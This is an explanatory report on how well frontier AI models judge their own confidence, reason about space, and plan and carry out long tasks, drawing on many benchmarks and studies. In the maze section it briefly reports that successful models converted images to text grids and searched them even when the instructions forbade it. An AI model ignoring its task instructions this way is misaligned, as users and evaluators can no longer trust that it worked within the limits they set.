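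The most knowledgeable model was not the most reliable. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong and gave a partial answer or none to about 10%. When it didn't give a fully correct answer, it therefore gave a wrong one roughly two times in three. Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon's was only 11%, which together with its net score implies that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong.

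Which of the two models is better depends on how much errors matter. With no penalty for errors, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 68 and Gemini 4 Carbon scores 59. With a penalty of 3, Claude Fable 5.1 would score close to zero and Gemini 4 Carbon about 45. Someone brainstorming quiz questions might reasonably choose Claude Fable 5.1, and someone looking up drug interactions might reasonably choose Gemini 4 Carbon.

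A low hallucination rate isn't enough either, because a model can achieve one by declining to answer nearly every question. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, but wasn't in the top three on net score, which implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the earlier version of the test, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%.

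### Making models bet on themselves

A model's stated confidence may only reflect how people usually talk about confidence. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) instead borrowed methods from research on animals, which cannot describe their own uncertainty. In the Delegate Game, a model sees a hard question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate whose track record it has seen. A model that can sense its own uncertainty should hand over the questions it would get wrong.

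Most recent models did this to some extent. Ackerman measured the link between a model's choices and its earlier results on the same questions, after removing the effect of visible clues such as the length and topic of the question. The strongest link among 17 models was 0.3, where 1 is a perfect link. When Ackerman used the spread of the model's token probabilities instead of its earlier results, the strongest link was nearly 0.5. This suggests that models have a useful internal signal of confidence but only partly use it.

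Several models misjudged which questions to delegate, handing over more of those that asked for a number although they were better than average at them. OpenAI's models tended to answer too many questions themselves, and some models hesitated to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough for the team to beat its better member, and it did so on two of the four question sets, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points.

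In Ackerman's Second Chance Game, a model is told that its previous answer was wrong and must choose a different one, but it isn't shown that answer, so it has to work out what it would have said. At best, models changed their answers about half as often as they should have. Models that did well in this game often did not do well at delegating, so predicting one's own answer seems to be a different skill from sensing confidence. Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, also found that models were generally poor at predicting features of their own output, including whether they would refuse a question or find it hard. Larger models were not consistently better.

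*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut) tests self-assessment by offering each model nine coding contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure. By the rule above, a model should accept a contract only if its chance of success is more than 50%. The researchers chose the contracts so that the model could do half of them, so accepting every contract earns nothing on average.

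Every model remained overconfident after seeing its own failures. GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates and made almost no profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half of the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious but no better at telling which contracts it could do. Barkan and colleagues found that each model's decisions were roughly sensible given its own estimates, so the bad bets came mainly from bad self-assessment. They had the models estimate without hidden reasoning, so the results may understate what reasoning models can do.

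### Are people any better?

A weakness counts as a capability gap only if people do clearly better. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, by Trent Cash and colleagues, compared people and chatbots on the same trivia questions. Before answering, people predicted their overall scores well, but afterwards they were so underconfident that they estimated scores below chance. Their confidence in individual answers was essentially unrelated to whether those answers were right. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude Sonnet were all better than people at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, though ChatGPT and Gemini were overconfident.

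*Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements* found a clearer human advantage. People's confidence fell as the tasks became harder, whereas GPT-4's stayed high. Both studies used models that are now old. They suggest that overconfidence is a gap on some tasks, but that people are a weak benchmark when the task is judging individual trivia answers.

### What reasoning training does

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the same scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticise in benchmarks. The model's confidence doesn't affect the reward, so nothing in the training discourages it from stating 99% when it should state 60%. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* reports that models trained this way are systematically overconfident. Ackerman found that models in thinking mode tended to put nearly all their probability on one answer,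 so their probabilities varied too little to show when they were unsure. Barkan and colleagues found that on longer software tasks, reasoning models predicted their own success no better than other models, and sometimes worse.

Reasoning does remove some errors outright. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and got 2 or 3 on ten tries. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model, spells the word out and reliably counts one. Developers can also include confidence in the reward. The usual way is the *Brier score*, which *RL-ARC* (2026) uses. If a model states confidence c, its penalty is (c − 1)² when it is right and c² when it is wrong. With a true chance p of being right, the expected penalty is

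p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on c, so the penalty is smallest when c = p. A model with a 60% chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.24 if it states 60% confidence and about 0.39 if it states 99%.

This doesn't always work in practice. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning models tend to state only a few confidence values when training starts, so they rarely try others and cannot learn that those would get a higher reward. First training the models to use a wider range improved both their calibration and their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones on 16 benchmarks. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* reports a different method that improved accuracy and calibration together in mathematics and coding.

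*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) analysed a model's errors before and after calibration training. Before training, the model was highly confident in most of its wrong answers. Afterwards it was usually uncertain when wrong, and its reasoning was no less accurate. The researchers concluded that the model already had information about its own uncertainty and that training mainly taught it to express this. Reasoning models' overconfidence therefore looks more like a result of the reward used in training than a lasting limit, and new training could reduce it quickly. However, the evidence comes largely from academic benchmarks, and calibration may be harder on long tasks.

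### Do agents act on their doubts?

An agent on a long task has to keep revising its estimate of success. Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 real software repair tasks and asked them to estimate their chance of success after every action. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task. The Sonnet models gained confidence quickly on tasks they went on to solve and more slowly on tasks they went on to fail. The newest models tested were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, both from 2025.

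Forecasting the news also calls for self-doubt, because no forecaster has all the information. Schwarz (2026), in *Measuring one way AIs lack self-awareness*, compared the written reasoning of four AI forecasters on 1,367 questions. The strongest, built by Schwarz's company FutureSearch, prominently discussed ways its forecast could be wrong in 37.8% of cases, compared with 9.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, 6.8% for GPT-5.4 and 4.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Adding two related habits, considering other viewpoints and looking for unlikely events, raises the totals to 61%, 15%, 9% and 7%, in the same order. These totals may count a forecast more than once if it shows more than one habit.

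Schwarz doesn't claim that these habits cause better forecasts. The comparison also favours FutureSearch's forecaster in one respect, because it routinely lists the strongest arguments against its prediction, whereas another model can consider how it might be wrong without writing that down.

### What the weakness predicts

The best-supported prediction is that models will make confident errors. GPT-5.5 made them on medical questions, and Claude Fable 5.1 often gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one. Gemini 4 Carbon does this much less often, so a forecaster needs figures for the particular model and should not assume that the strongest model does it least.

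A model weak in self-assessment is also likely to accept tasks it cannot do. The models in the contract game did so, and GPT-5.5 tried to answer many medical questions that had no known answer. Newer models may be better at this. GPT-6 Astra was good at declining causal questions that could not be answered from the data, as the previous section described. A sensible precaution is to include some impossible tasks when trying out an agent and count how many it accepts.

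There is less evidence that agents keep repeating a failed method. Rising confidence during a failing task would make this more likely, but Barkan and colleagues recorded the models' estimates without tracking whether they changed approach. In the contract game, some models responded to failure by taking fewer contracts. Several Sonnet models became much better at telling success from failure when the researchers asked them to reflect on work they had submitted. For those models, a review after the work is finished is a better guide to whether they succeeded than the confidence they state during the task.

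## How well do models reason about space?

A model that has misread a picture can't usefully check its answer to a question about it. Models can also get spatial questions wrong by losing track of where things are, failing to imagine them from another angle, or expecting objects to behave in ways they never do.

### Four skills and a question for each

*Perceiving a scene* means working out what objects are in it, where they are, and their size and angle. A typical task is to read the time from a picture of a clock.

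*Holding a layout in mind* means combining views from different moments or places. For example, after watching a video of a walk through a building, the viewer has to pick the correct sketch map from four that place the landmarks differently.

*Transforming a layout* means working out how it would look after a rotation or from another viewpoint. Suppose a picture shows a bat with a book above it and an apple to its right. Someone standing at the bat and facing the book would have the apple on their right. If the book were below the bat instead, the apple would be on their left.

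*Predicting physical events* means knowing what objects can and cannot do. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen, and when the screen lifts, the ball is gone. The viewer has to say whether this could happen.

The map and bat questions come from SPACE, a set of 15 tasks based on tests that psychologists use on people and animals. *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (Ramakrishnan, Wijmans et al., 2024) tested the leading models of the time on these tasks. After a first-person video, GPT-4o picked the right map 33% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 97% for people. On questions like the one about the bat, it scored 27% and people scored 80%, but it scored 70% on finding particular objects among distractors. The average score on tasks like these can therefore rise a lot while one skill stays at the level of guessing.

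### How the scores compare with people's

| Test | Earlier score | Later score | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of SPACE | 43.8% (GPT-4o) | 70.8% (GPT-5) | 88.9% |
| MindCube | 38.8% (GPT-4o) | 59.7% (GPT-5) | Above both models |
| ClockBench | 13.3% (best model, 2025) | 50.1% (best model, early 2026) | About 90% |
| IntPhys 2 | No earlier score | Near 50%, the level of guessing (2025) | Nearly 100% |
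| ARC-AGI-1 | 41% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 98.5% (GPT-6 Astra) | 64.2% |

Khoja and Hiscott report scores on SPACE and MindCube. Their human score for SPACE equals the human average over the eight small-scale picture tasks with four answer options, so they probably used only those tasks. GPT-5, released 15 months after GPT-4o, closed about 60% of the gap between GPT-4o and people on those tasks.

*MindCube* (2025) tests whether a model can build up a scene from a few images. According to *Geometrically-Constrained Agent for Spatial Reasoning* (2025), each question in MindCube's smaller version requires a model to work out a whole room from partial views, imagine the room from a new viewpoint, or combine four views at right angles in which objects hide one another.

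*IntPhys 2* (2025) tested whether models could tell videos of possible events from videos of impossible ones, and most could not. The impossible events break one of four rules: objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their properties, move without jumping from place to place, and don't pass through one another. The scores are from 2025, and there is less evidence about the newest models for physical prediction than for the other three skills.

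Clock reading improved quickly. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* (2025) covered the first results, in which the best model scored 13.3%. The 50.1% mentioned earlier comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Both figures predate GPT-6 Astra.

*Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of late-2026 models. It tested six models on 34 visual abilities in September, combining several benchmarks into one score per ability. The benchmarks include the small version of MindCube, but the paper gives no separate score for it, so we can't tell how far GPT-6 Astra has moved beyond GPT-5's 59.7%. The human figures come from the original benchmarks, not from a new group of people.

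| | Flat (2D) layouts | 3D scenes and several views | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0 | 89.6 | 78 |
| Qwen 3.8-Max | 89.1 | 77.0 | 70 |
| Kimi K3 | 87.0 | 76.8 | 48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.2 | 66.8 | 60 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 82.6 | 77.2 | 67 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 79.3 | 75.2 | 64 |
| People | 95.8 | 94.1 | No figure |

GPT-6 Astra has caught up with people on flat layouts and is 4.5 points behind on 3D scenes. The other models are clearly behind people on both. Claude Fable 5 trails people by 19 points on 3D scenes and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 27, although Anthropic and Google have released newer models since. A forecast that "AI" will struggle with 3D scenes is therefore much more likely to be right for some models than for others.

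GPT-6 Astra did less well in a November test. It scored 71.8% on 500 questions about 20 scenes in *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026), while Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is more than a year older, scored 74.2%. The difference is only 12 questions, so the two models are practically level, but a big general improvement in spatial reasoning should have put the newer one well ahead. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered more than 90% of the questions about height, depth and relative position, but only 50% of those about how far or in which direction something had moved, and 27% of those about distances.

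Rasheed and colleagues also found that models are weakest when a task needs exact geometry. GPT-6 Astra's error was about 1.4 times that of a specialised model when estimating depth across an image, and 2.3 times when reconstructing a 3D scene. Estimating distance isn't obviously a capability gap, though, because people aren't good at it either. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) found that GPT-5 had reached human level at measurement but failed some spatial questions that a child could answer.

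### Seeing or reasoning?

Researchers disagree about whether models fail these tests because they misread the images or because they reason badly about them. If misreading is the cause, a model should fail on gauges, floor plans and all kinds of diagrams but succeed when given the same information as text. Text should make little difference if the problem is reasoning.

Khoja and Hiscott think perception is the more likely problem. Part of their evidence comes from Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which the solver chooses the shape that completes a pattern. The best models scored 15 to 40 points higher on written descriptions of the puzzles than on the images, and beat most people. These models could evidently follow the logic when the puzzle was in words. But a description can also leave a model with less to work out. A model that reads "three dots inside a square" doesn't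 have to count the dots or tell them apart from the square, as someone looking at the picture would.

SPACE allows a fairer comparison because Ramakrishnan and colleagues presented most tasks both as images and as grids of typed characters, and tested people on both versions. On the bat-and-book task, GPT-4o scored 27% with images and 56% with text, while people scored 80% and 75%. The gap was much smaller with text, so misreading the images explains much of GPT-4o's failure on this task, but not all of it.

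Khoja and Hiscott also cite evidence from ARC-AGI, whose puzzles each show a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. When an engineer enlarged the grids without altering the logic, the models' scores fell sharply. If every cell becomes a block of four, for instance, a grid of 100 cells grows to 400, but the rule stays the same and a person would hardly notice the difference. Khoja and Hiscott take the drop in scores as a sign that the models' trouble is in perceiving the puzzle.

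That reading is open to question, because testers usually give models these grids as rows of numbers, so the models may not have seen an image at all. A person working from 400 digits would also find the larger puzzle harder. The experiment does show that a model's score at one size poorly predicts its score at another, but not whether the cause is poor vision, the length of the input, or difficulty in recognising many cells as one shape.

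On puzzles of ordinary size, the gap has since closed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.0% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 for that model, and 97.5% and 90.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. Only a new run with enlarged grids would show whether size still affects performance.

Mazes separate reading an image from reasoning about it more cleanly. In *From Pixels to BFS*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave models pictures of mazes and asked them to find the exact shortest route without tools. GPT-5.5 solved 96 of 100, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 31 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 6. When the Claude models received the correct maze as a text grid, Opus 4.7 solved 90% and Sonnet 4.6 solved 80%. Their reasoning was mostly good enough, but they had been misreading the pictures.

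OpenAI's models failed in a different way. When allowed no reasoning, GPT-5.4 solved all eight mazes that were empty or nearly so, but only one of 15 in which a quarter of the cells were walls. Rodríguez Salgado concludes that it saw the mazes correctly but could not plan a route. When allowed a moderate amount of reasoning, it solved 91 of 100 mazes from the same pictures, so it must have been able to get the walls from the image, which its success on empty mazes alone doesn't prove.

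The models that succeeded typically turned the picture into a text grid and searched it step by step, even when the instructions forbade this. ARC Prize saw related behavior in ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6 Astra kept track of the games in a compact notation of its own. Rodríguez Salgado argues that a high score gained this way is not evidence of humanlike spatial understanding. For forecasters, it matters more that the method needs more text as mazes grow. On mazes of 20 by 20 cells, GPT-5.5 solved only four of ten because it reached its text limit.

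Models' trouble reading clocks is mainly visual. In the newsletter article *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks*, synthsentience reports that models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip reaches the label, but their accuracy collapses when the tip stops short. This would explain why they misread the short hour hand more often than the minute hand. It also predicts errors on pressure gauges, compasses and speedometers.

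The leaderboard in ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* shows the same pattern. GPT-5's chat version scored 32.8%, while GPT-5 with a high reasoning setting scored 11.1%. The ordinary version of Qwen 3-VL, a large Chinese model, scored 39.4%, and its reasoning version scored 14.4%. Longer reasoning did not make up for misreading the dial, and it seems to have lowered the scores.

Models also make spatial mistakes on problems given only in text, though the best models now solve most short ones. On Snorkel AI's *SnorkelSpatial*, a set of questions about positions in a simple grid world, GPT-5.4 scored 99%. On the 80 questions in Snap's *Measuring Spatial Intelligence in LLMs*, GPT-5.5 scored 93.8% and Claude Fable 5 scored 88.8%.

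Models start to struggle with spatial reasoning when many conditions have to hold at once. *Spatial Competence Benchmark* (Vira and Harris, 2026) gave models written problems, such as building a dome from interlocking Lego bricks or joining points into triangles, and checked the answers by program. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 57.6% overall. All three models tested were best at working out a structure from rules, worse at building something, and worst at planning a series of actions in space. Many failed answers were right in each small part but wrong as a whole. For example, one model, asked to cut a square into pieces of specified shapes, reasoned correctly about the number of pieces and made valid cuts, but one piece had four sides instead of the required five.

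Most people couldn't do some of these tasks without a computer, so a low score on them doesn't establish a capability gap. It does show a reasoning fault that better vision would not fix. The cause of failure varies with the model and the task. To check the cause, a user can type out the contents of an image the model got wrong and ask again. If the model now answers correctly, it will probably have trouble with other dense images, and the user can often avoid the problem by supplying the data as text.

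### What has been tried

Developers have tried several remedies, and most of the measured gains are smaller than the gains from one generation of models to the next.

Much of the work on *spatial training data* and *3D inputs* uses VSI-Bench, a set of more than 5,000 questions about scanned indoor scenes. Some questions ask for a number, such as how many chairs are in a room, and others are multiple choice. GPT-4o scored 34.0. *SpatialMind* (2026), which gives a model information about 3D geometry along with the video, reached 72.3 with a model of about ten billion weights. *SpatialSpeak* (2026) reached 73.0 with a model less than half that size, after first training it to reconstruct scenes in 3D. *SpatialSpeak* also added three large collections of spatial training data and worked examples of spatial reasoning, so the whole gain can't be credited to the 3D training.

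Flaws in VSI-Bench make these scores even less reliable. *ReVSI* (2026) found that many official answers are inaccurate because the 3D scans behind them are noisy. Models also see only a sample of frames from each video, which may not show the object in question. In one setting, the frames shown were enough to answer 95% of the object-counting questions, but the official answer was correct for only 77%.

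Specialised training also does not seem to carry over well. *Show, Don't Tell* (2026) tested people and models on a wider range of spatial tasks. People scored 88%, GPT-5.4, a general model, scored 61%, and Spatial-MLLM, a model trained specially for spatial questions, scored 33%. The gap between people and the best model was widest on questions about perspective, at 51 points.

*Writing and coding while reasoning* help unevenly. In *Unleashing Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro's score rose only from 59.2 to 60.4 when it described the layout of a scene in text before answering. *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested open models trained to reason about images against the model they were built from. The reasoning models showed no general advantage across 13 spatial benchmarks. This fits the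 evidence from clocks and mazes, since a model can only reach the right answer by reasoning if it has extracted the right information from the image.

Running code gives larger gains where the difficulty is calculation. In Vira and Harris's tests, access to a code interpreter and web search raised overall scores by 3 to 9 points. It raised scores on the task of joining points into triangles by 36 to 56 points, because a standard program can solve that task completely. But GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse at planning with tools than without. *S-Agent* (2026), which equips a model with spatial tools, scored 46.4% on MMSI-Bench, a test about scenes shown in several images. That is 1.2 points above Gemini 3 Pro, the best commercial model in the comparison.

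Image generators that draw their answers have not yet outperformed models that write them. In *Show, Don't Tell*, the best image generator, GPT Image 2, scored 54% answering with pictures, while GPT-5.4 scored 61% answering in text. These are different models, so the result doesn't show whether drawing would help a single model reason. *MindCube* gave models extra views between the original ones, which unexpectedly did not help.

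*World models trained on video* learn to predict what happens next in a scene, which ought to teach them physics. Researchers test them with a method from studies of infants, who look longer at events that surprise them. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) explains that the evaluator computes how far each frame departs from the model's prediction and checks whether this "surprise" is greater for impossible videos than for possible ones. As its title suggests, video alone may not be enough. Google's video generator Veo 3 could simulate buoyancy and solve mazes without training on either task, according to Stanford HAI, which cites a study of more than 18,000 generated videos. However, producing a convincing video of a floating object is a weaker achievement than reliably spotting an impossible one, and IntPhys 2 measures only the latter.

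The biggest improvements have come from new general-purpose models. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 31 of Rodríguez Salgado's mazes, while Opus 4.6 solved four, and GPT-6 Astra beat the next-best model in Rasheed and colleagues' 3D comparison by 12 points. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and alignment, but doesn't say which of them improved its spatial reasoning, so the improvement is hard to extrapolate. Some of it also takes more computation, since GPT-6 Astra matched people on flat layouts only with a high reasoning setting.

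### What the weakness predicts

A model that is weak in spatial reasoning should click in the wrong places on a screen, misread engineering drawings, fumble objects and get lost. Results from 2026 support some of these predictions better than others.

*Computer use* fits the prediction poorly, at least for the best model. ScreenSpot-Pro tests whether a model can find the right item on a crowded, high-resolution screen of professional software. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7%, compared with 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous leading model. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests complete computer tasks, GPT-6 Astra earned 72.6% with partial credit. The two tests score different things, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that finding the right item on the screen is no longer the main obstacle to completing these tasks.

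Results on *engineering drawings* are similar. On BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, GPT-6 Astra scored 95.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol 83.3%, while Claude Fable 5 scored 67.5% on a slightly modified version. A prediction in early 2026 that models would keep failing such tasks would have been wrong about GPT-6 Astra by September, but more accurate for Claude Fable 5. Anything that depends on measuring from an image still needs checking, because GPT-6 Astra judges distance poorly.

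*Robotics* partly supports the prediction. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested the model on 12 simulated benchmarks of handling objects and moving around. GPT-6 Astra first studied recorded demonstrations and wrote itself notes and code, and it could take up to ten times the usual number of steps. Under those conditions it scored nearly perfectly on several benchmarks and reached 81.9% on RoboDojo, which requires precise work with two arms. The extra steps roughly tripled its success on RoboDojo because it could notice a failed grasp and try again.

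On eight real robot set-ups, this advantage largely disappeared. A real robot can't keep trying without risking damage, and the world keeps changing while the model thinks. GPT-6 Astra was good at picking things up from a table and sometimes moved the camera to get a better view. It had difficulty with soft objects, precise contact and long tasks, and it often failed to tell whether an action had worked. A weakness in exact geometry would explain the trouble with contact, and poor perception could explain some of the errors in judging success.

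Success at *navigation* depends on the length of the route. In the tests by Rasheed and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra reached its target 78% of the time using only the robot's camera and no map. No other model exceeded 70%. In the robotics study, GPT-6 Astra almost always succeeded at following spoken-style directions along routes similar to its demonstrations. Across the 12 benchmarks, its success rates were lowest on multi-stage navigation and long household chores, where it had to remember which subgoals it had already completed. In a separate household trial, it focused on the current step and lost track of changes it had made earlier, such as leaving a refrigerator open.

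## How well do models plan and carry out long tasks?

When GPT-6 Astra left the refrigerator open, it failed at planning as much as at spatial reasoning. It could do each step of the chore but lost track of the earlier ones. Many tests of planning leave this difficulty out. They give the model a complete description of a problem, ask for a list of actions that solves it, and check the list with a program. Real work also involves missing instructions, broken tools and early decisions that turn out to be wrong. In the family's house move, these tests would cover drawing up a valid schedule but not coping with the landlord's delay while carrying it out.

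### Stacking blocks

Researchers have used toy blocks to test machine planning since the 1970s. A hand can lift one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose a yellow block sits on a red one, a blue block stands beside them, and the goal is a tower with red on blue and blue on yellow. The shortest plan has six actions: lift yellow off red, put it on the table, pick up blue, put it on yellow, pick up red, and put it on blue. A solver that puts red on blue first has to undo that move, because blue can't be moved onto yellow with red on top of it.

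PlanBench, a benchmark from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, gives language models problems like this in words. Some versions disguise the names, so that picking up a block becomes "attack", stacking becomes "overcome", and a block on top of another "craves" it. The rules don't change, so the disguised version is no harder for a conventional planning program. GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary problems and almost none of the disguised ones. Kambhampati argued from such results that language models can't plan on their own. In his view, they recall plans that resemble the right one and are most useful for suggesting candidates that another program then checks.

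The claim was fair for the models of 2022 and 2023. In September 2024 the same group tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which solved 98% of the ordinary block problems and 53% of the disguised ones.

### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple were also sceptical about reasoning models. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), they tested the models on four puzzles that could be made harder in small steps. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the small versions reliably but failed every time beyond a certain size. Spelling out the method in the prompt did not help.

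The shortest Tower of Hanoi solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles its length, and 15 discs take 32,767 moves. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which lists the model Claude Opus as a co-author, Alex Lawsen replied that the models had no room to write out the longest answers. At about ten tokens a move (tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), 15 discs need about 330,000 tokens, and the Apple team allowed 64,000. Several models succeeded when asked instead to write a short program that prints the solution.

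Lawsen also noticed that some of the puzzles had no solution, yet the Apple team had marked the models wrong for failing them. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people cross in a small boat, under rules about who may be left with whom. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three.

Both objections are correct, but length doesn't explain every failure, because the models were already failing at around ten discs, where the answer needs only about 10,000 tokens. They may have slipped somewhere in a thousand moves, as a person might, or stopped short of writing out a tedious list. Neither would show that they didn't know how to solve the puzzle. But the Apple results did show that a model could know a method and still fail to apply it a thousand times in a row.

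### Models against planning programs

Newer models can write long plans. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, report that GPT-5 wrote a correct 1,729-step plan for a puzzle about lifts. Their study, which they have since extended to models from 2026, uses much harder problems than PlanBench. Its block problems have up to 477 blocks, and some plans exceed 1,000 steps, while PlanBench's have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps.

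Corrêa and colleagues wrote 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains taken from a 2023 competition for planning programs. The domains include stacking blocks, delivering goods by truck and pushing boxes around a warehouse. Each model received the rules, starting position and goal in a formal language, and had no tools. A separate program checked every plan, and any valid plan counted, however long. The researchers compared the models with LAMA, a planning program often used for comparison, and two winners of the 2023 competition, giving each of these three programs 30 minutes per problem. They also replaced every name with a random string of characters.

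| | Solved of 360, ordinary names | Solved of 360, disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (competition winner) | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar (competition winner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all three programs on the ordinary problems and solved only 14 fewer when the names were disguised. Memory of similar puzzles could have helped, because its written reasoning shows that it often recognised a familiar puzzle behind the disguise, such as the box-pushing one. But memory can't be the main explanation. Gemini recognised only four of the eight domains, and it kept 95% of its successes in the four it never recognised, compared with 93% in the others.

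Results differ greatly between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems in a repetitive domain about tightening nuts, where Scorpion Maidu solved 30. In a domain about planning the movements of Mars rovers, it solved 16 and LAMA solved 34. Planning programs are also still clearly better at finding the shortest plan, and they usually need only seconds on an ordinary processor, while a large language model needs racks of specialised chips. A company with a well-defined scheduling problem may still do better to have a model translate the problem for a planning program than to have the model write the schedule itself.

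As a forecast about AI, "cannot plan" failed within about three years. The original claim was arguably only ever about models that answer at once, because Kambhampati's group treated reasoning models as a separate case. Corrêa and colleagues did not test people, but few people could rearrange 477 blocks without a mistake. The best models probably no longer have a capability gap on fully described puzzles.

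### Measuring long work

Block puzzles contain no surprises. For longer and messier work, the most widely used measure is the *time horizon*, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check each result. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them, and averages the times of those who succeed to get each task's length. It then runs the agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results, which has this form:

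P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / T)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, T is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If T is 16 hours and β is 0.86, the model has an 80% chance of success on tasks of about 3.2 hours, which is its 80% horizon.

A 16-hour horizon refers to the time a capable newcomer would need for a task, not the time an agent spends on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and somebody who already knows the project would often need less time than the newcomer. METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could share them out. Its typical long task is more like repairing a complex system in which every fix exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers what has already been tried can understand. This makes the time horizon the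 closest thing to a direct measure of long-horizon planning.

By May 2026 the tasks had become too easy to measure the limits of the best models, and METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Replacing the tasks is expensive. The forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars.

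In November, METR published results on harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The paper estimates that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested.

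METR also tested models on work that needs judgement, and they did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes one task in which models had to design new tests of AI. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

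### From test tasks to real work

Critics have long doubted that METR's tasks resemble real jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR's researchers had themselves pointed out: a program can score every task, no task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. A real project may differ in all of these ways.

Since September 2026, companies have published figures on their own agents' work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the share of tasks its agents completed alone rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The 50% horizon on this work was therefore a little under three hours in October, roughly a tenth of METR's figure of 27 hours.

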